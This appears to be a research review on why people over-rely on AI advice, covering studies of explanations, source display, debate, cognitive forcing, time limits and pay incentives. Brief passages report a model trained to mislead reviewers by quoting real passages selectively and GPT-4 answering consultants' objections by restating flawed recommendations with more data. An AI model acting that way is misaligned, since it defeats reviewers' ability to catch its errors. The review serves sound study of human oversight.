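The experiment is better evidence that reasons failed to help than that they made decisions worse. Both versions of the paper report that adding reasons did not improve the quality of decisions. The 2025 version also reported that both groups with AI did better than unaided screeners, while the latest version reports this only for the group given a recommendation without reasons. The number of evaluators and proposals is the same, so the difference presumably comes from the analysis. The four experts could also be wrong,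 especially about an unusual proposal.

### Facts and matters of judgement

The earlier version separated objective criteria for rejecting a proposal, which a screener could settle by looking at facts, from subjective ones, which called for an opinion. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw its reasons. Seeing the reasons made no significant difference when the grounds were objective. Lane and colleagues found the same pattern among experts and non-experts.

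This fits the idea that people rely on written reasons when they can't easily check them. Suppose GPT-4 rejects a proposal because it lacks a working prototype. The screener can check whether there is one. But if GPT-4 rejects it for not being original enough, the screener has to judge originality independently after reading GPT-4's fluent opinion.

The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had seen reasons. The researchers did not control how much people clicked, so checking may have led screeners to disagree, or screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support for their view.

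### Why reasons can act as a cue

Giving reasons normally takes some competence. For example, someone who recommends a restaurant and can describe the menu has probably eaten there. Khanna and colleagues cite research by Graeber, Roth and Schesch, who found that explanations helped true information spread between people more than they helped false information, mainly because people gave richer explanations for correct answers.

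A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Khanna and colleagues argue that AI explanations of right and wrong diagnoses differ little in richness, so people can't judge AI advice by how rich its explanation is, as they can with human advisers. A reader may take the presence of reasons as a sign of quality and never examine them. Similarly, the longer chatbot explanations raised people's confidence without improving their discernment.

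Checking the reasons also takes effort. A screener with many proposals to review must either return to the application or accept an explanation that already sounds complete. The explanation may even give the screener a false sense of understanding the decision, which psychologists call an illusion of explanatory depth. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) cites earlier research linking this illusion to overreliance, especially when explanations are hard to verify. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) argues that explanations fail to end overreliance because people habitually use mental shortcuts.

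If reviewers respond to the mere presence of reasons, meaningless reasons should affect them too. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) included meaningless reasons as a control in a series of experiments on forecasts of a household's electricity use. They attribute the rise in confidence to the presence of text rather than its content. But their judges were language models standing in for people, so the result is only weak evidence about human reviewers.

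Explanations can also make people reject advice for poor reasons. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research in which an AI system predicted from short biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted words about the job. They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

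In a 2022 working paper, DeStefano and co-authors describe a related problem they call overconfident troubleshooting. Decision makers rejected advice from an algorithm they could interpret because they overestimated their understanding of the process behind it. In both cases the explanation changed how often people agreed with the AI without helping them judge better when to agree.

### When reasons make checking cheaper

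Helena Vasconcelos, a researcher at Stanford, argues that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives her example of an earlier experiment in which an AI system summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the AI's work by studying the summary and explanation was as hard as checking it by reading the passage, so it was unsurprising that people accepted the AI's answer.

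On this view, explanations failed in many experiments because they did not save the reviewer any work. They should help when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos and her colleagues tested this in 2023 with mazes. Finding the way out of a large maze is slow, but if the AI draws its route, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

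Mazes are unusual in that a wrong route contains a visible fault, such as crossing a wall. Some AI output can also be checked directly. A programmer can run a test that supposedly shows a bug, and an accountant can add up the figures behind a total. A paragraph on why a health project lacks originality can't be checked this way. Its reader can judge whether the argument is coherent, but a coherent argument may still be wrong.

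Vasconcelos therefore disagrees with Lane and colleagues less than it first appears. Vasconcelos does not claim that every explanation will help, and the MIT Solve experiment tested written explanations about proposals that screeners could assess only by reading the proposals. The practical question is how often a developer can turn a judgement into something a reviewer can check quickly.

### Explanations for medical students

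Medical diagnosis has clearer right answers than innovation screening. Khanna and colleagues recruited 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital and paid them according to how accurate their judgements were. Each student considered 15 cases based on real patients, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The students first estimated the probability of each diagnosis, then saw advice from GPT-4 and estimated the probabilities again. The advice was right 73.4% of the time.

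The students saw the advice as either a single diagnosis or a set of probabilities, with or without an explanation. Explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. These nearly equal effects suggest that explanations made students more willing to follow the AI but little or no better at telling good advice from bad.

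Explanations still helped on average because the advice was usually right. In 1,000 cases, GPT-4 would be right in 734 and wrong in 266. The explanations would produce about 32 more correct diagnoses and about 12 more errors, a net gain of roughly 2 percentage points. The paper reports a net gain of 3.2 points, but this appears to leave out the losses from wrong advice.

The value of the trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The gain would disappear if each additional error did more than about two and a half times as much harm as each additional correct diagnosis did good. A hospital would also want to know which patients the explanations affected, since a missed cancer and a misidentified rash count equally in an accuracy score.

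Students who were unsure before they saw the advice responded to it most strongly. With explained advice, their accuracy rose 13.8 points when GPT-4 was right and fell 14.4 points when it was wrong. Confident students changed little in either case. By the same weighting, the unsure students gained about 6 points on average, although the paper stresses the danger to them.

Before each piece of advice, the students estimated how much they would learn from it, and they underestimated the persuasiveness of explained advice by 23%. Giving probabilities instead of a single diagnosis did not solve the problem, because explanations made those more persuasive too. If an organisation asks its reviewers whether explanations sway them, they may likewise underestimate the effect.

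Khanna and colleagues suggest giving explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold. They calculate that this would be worth 25% to 40% more than giving explanations in every case. The threshold would help only if the AI's confidence reliably indicated its accuracy. It would also leave doubtful cases without explanations, where a doctor might most want something to check.

### Making the explanation more persuasive

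If explanations work by persuasion, a more persuasive one might do more damage. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Half judged whether secondary-school students would pass a course, using facts such as study time and absences. The other half judged whether people in old census data earned more than a set income.

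Every participant saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length and appeared word by word to encourage people to read them. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

Accuracy did not differ significantly by explanation style (p = .44) or by whether people saw an explanation at all. However, people followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanations, some of which used exaggerated or manipulative language, did not increase reliance further. They slowed people down, perhaps because readers found them odd or unconvincing.

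The researchers also analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which would explain why the extra reliance did not improve accuracy. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

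| | Participants more accurate than the AI |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 24 of 80 |
| Neutral explanation | 25 of 80 |
| Somewhat persuasive explanation | 18 of 80 |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | 19 of 80 |

Fewer people beat the AI when the explanations were written to persuade, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These results look milder than those from the medical students, but the two studies are compatible. A net effect of 2 percentage points would be hard to detect with 80 people in each explanation group. Overall accuracy alone also understates the effect, because the gains when the advice is right and the losses when it is wrong partly cancel.

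More surprisingly, stronger rhetoric did not add to the effect of a plain explanation. Rewriting explanations in a neutral tone may therefore achieve little, since the neutral ones increased reliance the most. The explanations in this task also gave people nothing new to check. They were interpretations of a table of facts already on the screen, and nobody could look up whether the student had passed.

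### Showing the sources

A more promising remedy is to give reviewers the evidence instead of an account of it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in a fact-checking task. The task used claims that people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool others, such as "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons." Half were true.

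Eighty people each checked 20 claims. One group saw only the claims. Another saw ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw a verdict and explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those paragraphs. A fourth group saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and a fifth saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it.

People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. People also worked much faster with the explanation, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half, so on these figures it looks like the better tool.

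The results change when the claims are divided by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right. Each claim is either true or false, so anyone who answered wrongly when the verdict was wrong gave the same answer as GPT-3.5. The last column shows sensitivity (d′) calculated from the averages.

| | Same answer as AI when it was right | Same answer as AI when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 |
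| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 46% | 0.91 |
| AI explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |

Only the people in the last row saw the verdict. Their explanations helped them tell right verdicts from wrong ones better than people with no help, but not as well as people who read the paragraphs. They were also much more inclined to agree with the AI's answer. When the verdict was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who read the paragraphs.

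Many said they found the explanation convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the subject and trusted the AI. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so the errors did not seem to make them look harder.

The study was small. Each group had 16 people, and each person shown explanations saw about four wrong ones. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, and newer models would get more of these claims right. Reviewers would then see fewer errors, but that alone would not help them notice the ones that remain.

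Showing the paragraphs and the explanation together reduced overreliance compared with the explanation alone. It did not make people more accurate than the paragraphs alone did, even though the explanation cited them. The benefit of the sources depended on people taking the time to read them, and for nearly a fifth of the claims, the ten paragraphs did not contain all the necessary evidence.

Newer systems try to reduce how much reviewers have to read. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a tool for assessing documents against criteria. Reviewers record their own assessment before they see the AI's. For each criterion, the tool then shows the AI's justification beside excerpts from the document and the relevant policy clause. Reviewers can check whether the excerpts support the conclusion without repeating the whole assessment.

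This is closer to the drawn route through the maze, because reviewers can check the AI's claims against the source. If the AI says that a grant application has no budget for staff training and cites page 12, the reviewer can turn to page 12, but may miss a training budget on page 30. An excerpt makes it easy to catch a claim that its source does not support, but helps much less in finding evidence that the AI left out. The story model trained by Wen and colleagues misled reviewers partly by quoting real passages selectively. A trial of an evidence-first tool should therefore plant errors of omission as well as false citations.

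### Showing the case against

Reviewers might notice omissions if someone argued the other side. Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one explanation of why each claim was true and another of why it was false. People who read both relied on the AI too much less often, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who read the Wikipedia paragraphs.

One difficulty is that the model has to argue for a falsehood every time. The explanation opposing the true claim about Neptune cited proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had already visited, and presented the planet's 14 known moons as contradicting the claim that it had more than 13. Those errors are easy to see, but a better writer could make the false side as convincing as the true one and leave the reader with no way to choose.

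The group with contrasting explanations also saw no verdict from the AI. People cannot defer to a verdict they have not seen, so some of the fall in overreliance may have come from hiding it. An experiment could separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of hiding the verdict by showing the contrasting explanations with and without it. According to Okoone, the MIT Solve researchers also propose testing reasons for and against a decision.

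AI safety researchers have studied a more elaborate version called debate. Two experts, who may be people or AI systems, defend opposite answers to a judge who knows less than they do. The researchers hope each expert will expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to decide which objections are valid.

Early results were mixed. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people one written argument for each of two answers to a hard question about a text, and found that the arguments did not improve accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had human debaters answer each other over several rounds. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

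In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found a similar benefit with AI debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who had neither the text nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth, because a persuasive opponent gave them a reason to doubt a persuasive falsehood. Marusich and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from making a single explanation more persuasive.

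The judges in these later experiments could also see quotations that the system had checked against the text, so the gain may have come from verified evidence as well as from hearing both sides. The judges could not read the text themselves, so an honest debater was more useful to them than it would be to a reviewer who has the source open.

Later work has been less encouraging about helping people supervise a model that is already accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers with various kinds of assistance, none of which worked better overall than letting people consult the model freely. Outperforming an accurate model is a demanding standard, because a reviewer who overrules it will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. But it is the relevant standard for an organisation deciding whether human review improves on the AI's unreviewed output.

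A reviewer could also challenge the AI to defend its answer. Researchers examined the GPT-4 logs of Boston Consulting Group consultants who had done this. According to a summary by TinyFish, an AI company, GPT-4 did not disclose its limitations when the consultants objected to errors. It restated its position with more supporting data, which made the flawed recommendations harder to catch. Because GPT-4 produced both the claim and the evidence for it, consultants who wanted an independent check had to look outside the conversation.

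## Making reviewers think first: the cognitive forcing experiment

Showing reviewers the evidence helps only if they look at it, so some researchers have tried changing when the AI system's answer appears. Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept the AI's answer.

### Origins in medicine

Doctors who make a wrong diagnosis often know enough to make the right one, but a bias misleads them or they combine the findings badly. Medical schools can teach students about these biases in advance. Cognitive forcing adds a step while the doctor is deciding, such as a checklist, a pause to reconsider the case (a diagnostic time-out) or a requirement to give an explicit reason for ruling out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* cites studies suggesting that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching about biases does.

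In that 2021 paper, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied the idea to AI advice. They hoped it would make people examine the AI's explanations rather than take them as a sign of competence.

### The meal-planning experiment

Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and chose which ingredient contained the most carbohydrate. They then chose a replacement that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten options. Every meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than the rest.

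The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. In 75% of cases, it identified the right ingredient to remove. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrate. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so an attentive person could notice that, say, the rice was missing.

In the two ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, and one of these designs also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The researchers compared them with three forcing designs:

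- **Advice on request:** the suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- **Own answer first:** participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Enforced wait:** a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.

A sixth version had no AI. The results cover 199 crowdworkers, who were randomly assigned a different version for each of two blocks of questions. Each block had 12 scored questions, three of them with wrong advice.

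| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Best complete swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best complete swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs removed the right ingredient more than three times as often as people with ordinary explanations. But people without AI did much better on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Overall accuracy was practically the same with forcing as with ordinary explanations, although the researchers had predicted an improvement. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show which one works best.

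### Better judgement or more rejection

Forcing may have improved people's sensitivity (d′), their ability to tell right advice from wrong, or only made them warier of all advice. The published averages allow a rough check, because nine of the 12 scored questions in each block had right advice. On those questions, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. When the advice was wrong, the share who followed it fell from 64% to 48%. Sensitivity therefore rose from about 0.22 to 0.49. If people had only become warier, the same drop in following wrong advice would have reduced the 72% to about 57%, rather than 67%.

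So people seem to have become more discerning as well as less inclined to agree. When the AI was wrong, they made other mistakes about as often as before, so those who stopped following it mostly found the right ingredient. But both d′ values are low, and they come from rounded averages in which a right answer counts as accepted advice even if the person would have reached it alone.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Forcing lost 5 correct answers per 100 cases when the AI was right and gained 19 per 100 when the AI was wrong. At these rates, total accuracy would improve only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If it was wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points. The 5-point loss could be due to chance, and a wrong approval may do far more harm than a wrong rejection. But the AI in this experiment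 was right 75% of the time, and the result may not carry over to a much more accurate one.

### How each design might work

Answering first limits anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *To Trust or to Think* cites an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in which people made better decisions if they decided alone before seeing an algorithm's recommendation. Answering first also lets reviewers compare their own answer with the AI's. If the answers differ, reviewers know the case needs another look, and they may be curious about why the AI disagreed.

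The usefulness of the comparison depends on how accurate the reviewer's own answers are. Suppose a reviewer is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and an AI is right on 90, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 questions. Those 26 include eight of the AI's ten mistakes, so the reviewer can concentrate on about a quarter of the questions. The other two mistakes go unnoticed because the reviewer makes them too.

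But the AI is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements. A reviewer who always keeps their first answer will get 80 questions right, and one who always defers to the AI will get 90. To do better than the AI alone, the reviewer has to settle at least 19 of the disagreements correctly. Noticing a disagreement isn't enough to settle it correctly, and people may look for reasons to defend the answer they have already given.

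*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two measures for this. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. In the example, people had 18 chances to do the first and eight to do the second. Stubbornness raises relative self-reliance and lowers relative AI reliance, whereas better judgement can raise both.

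Showing advice only on request is a milder form of cognitive forcing. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that it may engage people by appealing to their curiosity and letting them decide when to see the advice. It may also avoid the resistance people can feel when unsolicited advice contradicts them. But someone who asks for the advice immediately gets much the same experience as with an ordinary explanation, and someone who never asks misses correct advice.

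An enforced wait gives people time to form their own idea before testing it against the explanation, but it doesn't make them use the time that way. The interface records the same 30-second delay whether a crowdworker studies the photograph or checks messages. Hard-to-read fonts also slowed people down without improving their answers.

### Who benefits and who objects

Before the experiment, the researchers worried that cognitive forcing would mostly help people who already like to think. They measured need for cognition with four questions and split participants into a higher and a lower half. The table shows the same rough calculation for each half's choices of which ingredient to remove.

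| | Right when AI was right | Followed AI when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition, ordinary explanations | 85% | 77% | 0.31 |
| High need for cognition, forcing | 81% | 57% | 0.70 |
| Low need for cognition, ordinary explanations | 57% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Low need for cognition, forcing | 50% | 37% | 0.33 |

Cognitive forcing seems to have improved discernment more among participants high in need for cognition. Among those low in need for cognition, much of the change looks like a general reluctance to take the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly increased how often the high group found the best complete swap, from 2% to 11%. The low group's increase, from 3% to 6%, was not significant.

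The evidence for a gap between the groups is weaker than it may appear because the researchers tested each group separately. A significant gain in one group and a nonsignificant gain in the other do not establish that the gains differ. When the AI was wrong, both groups improved significantly at choosing which ingredient to remove, by 21 and 17 percentage points.

If the gap is real, it is a problem for any organisation that uses forcing to protect against inattentive reviewers. Having to wait or answer first does not make someone enjoy working out the problem, and a person can enter any first answer and then accept the AI's. The experiment may also have missed the people who most need help, because the researchers recruited 260 people and excluded 49 who repeatedly chose ingredients that were not on the plate.

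Participants also rated the versions on a five-point scale:

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use it frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Average ratings of the forcing designs differed significantly from those of ordinary explanations only on complexity, and ratings did not differ significantly among the forcing designs. These results support a milder conclusion than the one in the paper's abstract, that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The researchers also found that people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This could be because trusting people follow advice more often, whichever design they use.

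People high in need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than ordinary explanations, although they seemed to benefit most from forcing. People low in need for cognition showed no such dislike, so Buçinca and her colleagues suggest that stricter forcing might help this group and be acceptable to it.

They also propose using forcing only on the few decisions where it is likely to matter. This would require predicting when a person is about to rely on the AI unwisely. One possible signal is how much the person already trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) found that prior trust was strongly correlated with decisions to rely on a simulated assistant, among both laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses.

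### Partial explanations

A forcing design can also leave some of the reasoning for the reviewer to complete. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

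People who saw partial explanations followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw none, and people who saw full explanations followed them least often. This is some evidence against the idea that withholding information makes people think. In both tasks, however, as in the maze experiment, an explanation can point to something quick to check, such as a path's length or a misspelled word. When checking is that easy, hiding part of the explanation may only make checking harder.

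As in 2021, people high in need for cognition benefited more. Sander de Jong, who led the experiments, writes in a later workshop paper, *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), that people engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason independently and otherwise relied on the AI. A reviewer who feels unable to judge a case independently may therefore respond to forcing by deferring to the AI.

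### How consistent the effects are

Two reviews from 2026 cover this research. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) review 56 studies, according to a published summary. They conclude that getting people to engage with AI advice is valuable but has drawbacks. They also argue that researchers too often overlook whether their tasks resemble real decisions.

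The companion review by Raees and Papangelis covers 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It classifies the interventions' effect as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Some of the negative entries describe circumstances, such as a difficult task, rather than attempts to help.

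The review lists cognitive forcing among the positive results, but the study it cites is the 2021 experiment, so the listing isn't an independent replication. The review also counts 13 studies that measured overreliance but only eight that measured underreliance, or rejecting correct advice. Both measures are needed to tell whether people are judging the advice well or are just suspicious of it.

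In 20 of the 22 studies, participants answered alone before they saw the AI's advice, because measures such as relative self-reliance require an initial answer. This standard research procedure is also a possible remedy for overreliance. If it works, these experiments may underestimate how often people follow wrong advice from ordinary products, which show the answer immediately. An experiment also cannot test whether answering first helps if every participant does it.

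Most of the participants were also novices, and most studies covered one-off interactions. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether a professional would still think carefully after being made to answer a hundred times.

### Long reports and code

Having reviewers make their own judgement first is practical when they can do it quickly from the same evidence as the AI, as when a radiologist classifies a mammogram. It is much less practical when the AI has written a 30-page report or a large program. The reviewer would have to do the whole job again, and two good versions could differ in so many ways that comparing them would not show which differences were errors.

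One alternative is to ask reviewers to judge the approach before they accept the result. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. The five writing tasks included analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing or inappropriate step, that carried over into the draft.

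Participants reviewed the AI's work rather than doing the tasks themselves. They rated whether it was ready to use, then rated it again and wrote feedback. Between the two ratings, some answered one prompt about the plan, some answered two, and a control group answered none. For the assumptions prompt, participants identified what the AI had taken for granted in a particular step. For the what-if prompt, they identified the most critical step and described what would happen if it changed or failed.

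People missed planted errors least often with the assumptions prompt and most often with the what-if prompt, a significant difference (p = .008). The assumptions group also rejected sound work least often, so there is no sign that they had only become more suspicious. But neither prompt group differed significantly from the control group on either measure. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of prompt matters than that using a prompt helps.

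A further analysis in the paper is hard to interpret because two of its results contradict the raw results. It associates the assumptions prompt with less accurate feedback than no prompt, and it shows people being more accurate on the tasks with errors. The analysis may therefore have predicted inaccurate feedback, rather than accurate feedback, by mistake.

In separate interviews with 12 people, both prompts led them to examine steps they had skipped, and they often went back to the source material to answer, which suggests how such prompts could help. In the main experiment, participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

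A code reviewer could commit to part of an answer first, for example by listing the cases a program must handle before reading it. Ghosh and colleagues point to related work by Kazemitabaar and colleagues with novice programmers. The most effective method tested there had learners reason through a solution step by step before they saw the AI's code. The extra work was meant to give those learners practice, which an experienced programmer reviewing code all day would not need. Listing cases takes less time, but it can expose only failures in cases the reviewer thought to list.

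## Time limits, pay and feedback: the cognitive surrender experiments

Cognitive forcing changes the interface, but an organisation can also change working conditions by giving reviewers more time, paying them for accuracy or telling them when they were wrong. In the elaboration likelihood model, more time increases reviewers' ability to examine the evidence, and pay increases their motivation to do so. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested both kinds of change in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny.

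### A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer

The experiments used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

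Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles because many people have seen the originals. Checking the tempting answer takes a few seconds of arithmetic, but people have to think to check it.

### Study 1: a chatbot that was often wrong

In the first experiment, 359 people attempted the puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone. The other 238 could consult GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in a chat window as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short rationale.

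People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chat window got 71.0% right when the AI's answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was faulty. Those two figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat. They consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones.

The last figure overstates the damage, because many people would have given the faulty answer anyway. If the AI made no difference when people did not consult it, the 14.3-point fall in accuracy came entirely from the 52.8% of puzzles with a faulty AI answer on which they did. That is about 27 correct answers lost per 100 consultations. In most of the other cases where people followed the AI, it probably confirmed a mistake they would have made alone.

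Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more faulty answers were not significantly less confident.

### Study 2: a 30-second limit

The second experiment gave 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle, with a countdown, and let another 257 take as long as they liked. Everyone could consult the AI except on one randomly placed puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on that puzzle and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others.

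But people followed faulty advice at similar rates with the time limit (72.3%) and without it (74.6%), even though those with unlimited time could easily have tested the AI's answer. Giving people time therefore doesn't mean they will use it. The fact-checkers who saw AI explanations also had no deadline, but they spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

The time limit still did harm that the similar rates don't show, because people who doubt the AI need time to work out the right answer. Shaw and Nave pooled their three experiments and examined cases where people consulted the AI and got a faulty answer. Under the time limit, people rejected that answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than without the limit. They rejected it but gave another wrong answer 13.8% of the time. They followed the AI in the remaining 80% or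 so of cases. That is more than the 72.3% in the separate analysis of Study 2, perhaps because the two analyses treated unanswered puzzles differently.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from timeouts rather than worse reasoning. Shaw and Nave scored timeouts as errors, and consulting the chatbot used up part of the 30 seconds. Timeouts may also explain why people under the limit followed correct advice less often (67.4%, compared with 80.3% without the limit).

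In the pooled data, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both with accurate AI and with no AI. Shaw and Nave write that accurate AI buffered the effects of time pressure, but it raised accuracy without shrinking the drop caused by the limit. Under the limit, frequent users who received correct advice got 71.3% of puzzles right, well above what people managed without AI.

### Study 3: bonuses with immediate feedback

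The third experiment, run online with 450 people, used bonuses and feedback to motivate one group to answer correctly. People in that group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The control group had neither bonuses nor feedback. The table shows the share of puzzles each group got right.

| | Control | Bonuses and feedback |
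|---|---|---|
| No AI (one puzzle per person) | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI available and correct | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI available and faulty | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People with bonuses and feedback overrode 42.3% of the faulty answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of the AI. Calculating sensitivity (d′) from the average follow rates in all three experiments makes the contrast with extra time clear:

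| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Study 2, no limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| Study 3, control | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Study 3, bonuses and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

These figures are rough because people chose when to consult the AI and sometimes reached the same answer independently. But Study 3 shows a large improvement in discernment.

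The improvement was not specific to AI advice, however. It was largest, at nearly 22 points, when people had no AI. People in the bonus group still followed more than half of the faulty answers. Faulty AI left them about 19 points below their own unaided accuracy, compared with 12 points for the control group. They had become better at solving the puzzles, so there were more cases where wrong advice could replace a correct answer.

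The same people received both bonuses and feedback, so it is unclear which of them helped. This matters in practice because an employer can pay for accuracy, at least where someone later establishes the right answer, but can rarely tell a reviewer straight away whether an approval was correct. The main exception is when the employer has planted errors to test the reviewer.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) provide some evidence on money alone in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, choosing questions that the AI almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

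Among people with access to AI, the payments raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17% in one experiment, from 11% to 16% in the next and from 7% to 14% in the last. People without AI got 27% to 33% right. Where people could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked less often. But the AI's advice was nearly always wrong, so the experiments cannot show whether the payments improved people's judgement or made them generally more reluctant to use AI.

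These gains are about half the size of the 15-point gain on faulty puzzles in Study 3, so feedback may have produced much of that gain. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ. Thinking harder can help someone solve the bat-and-ball puzzle, but it can't help them recall a turtle they never noticed. Pay did not protect the reviewers in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment either, apparently because they could not find the faults.

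### From puzzles to review work

People in Shaw and Nave's experiments could ignore the AI and solve the puzzle alone, but a reviewer usually cannot, because the AI's output is what they are reviewing. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether this choice matters by showing the advice automatically in their last experiment, and the results barely changed. When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 35% of the time without the AI and 1% of the time with its answer on the screen.

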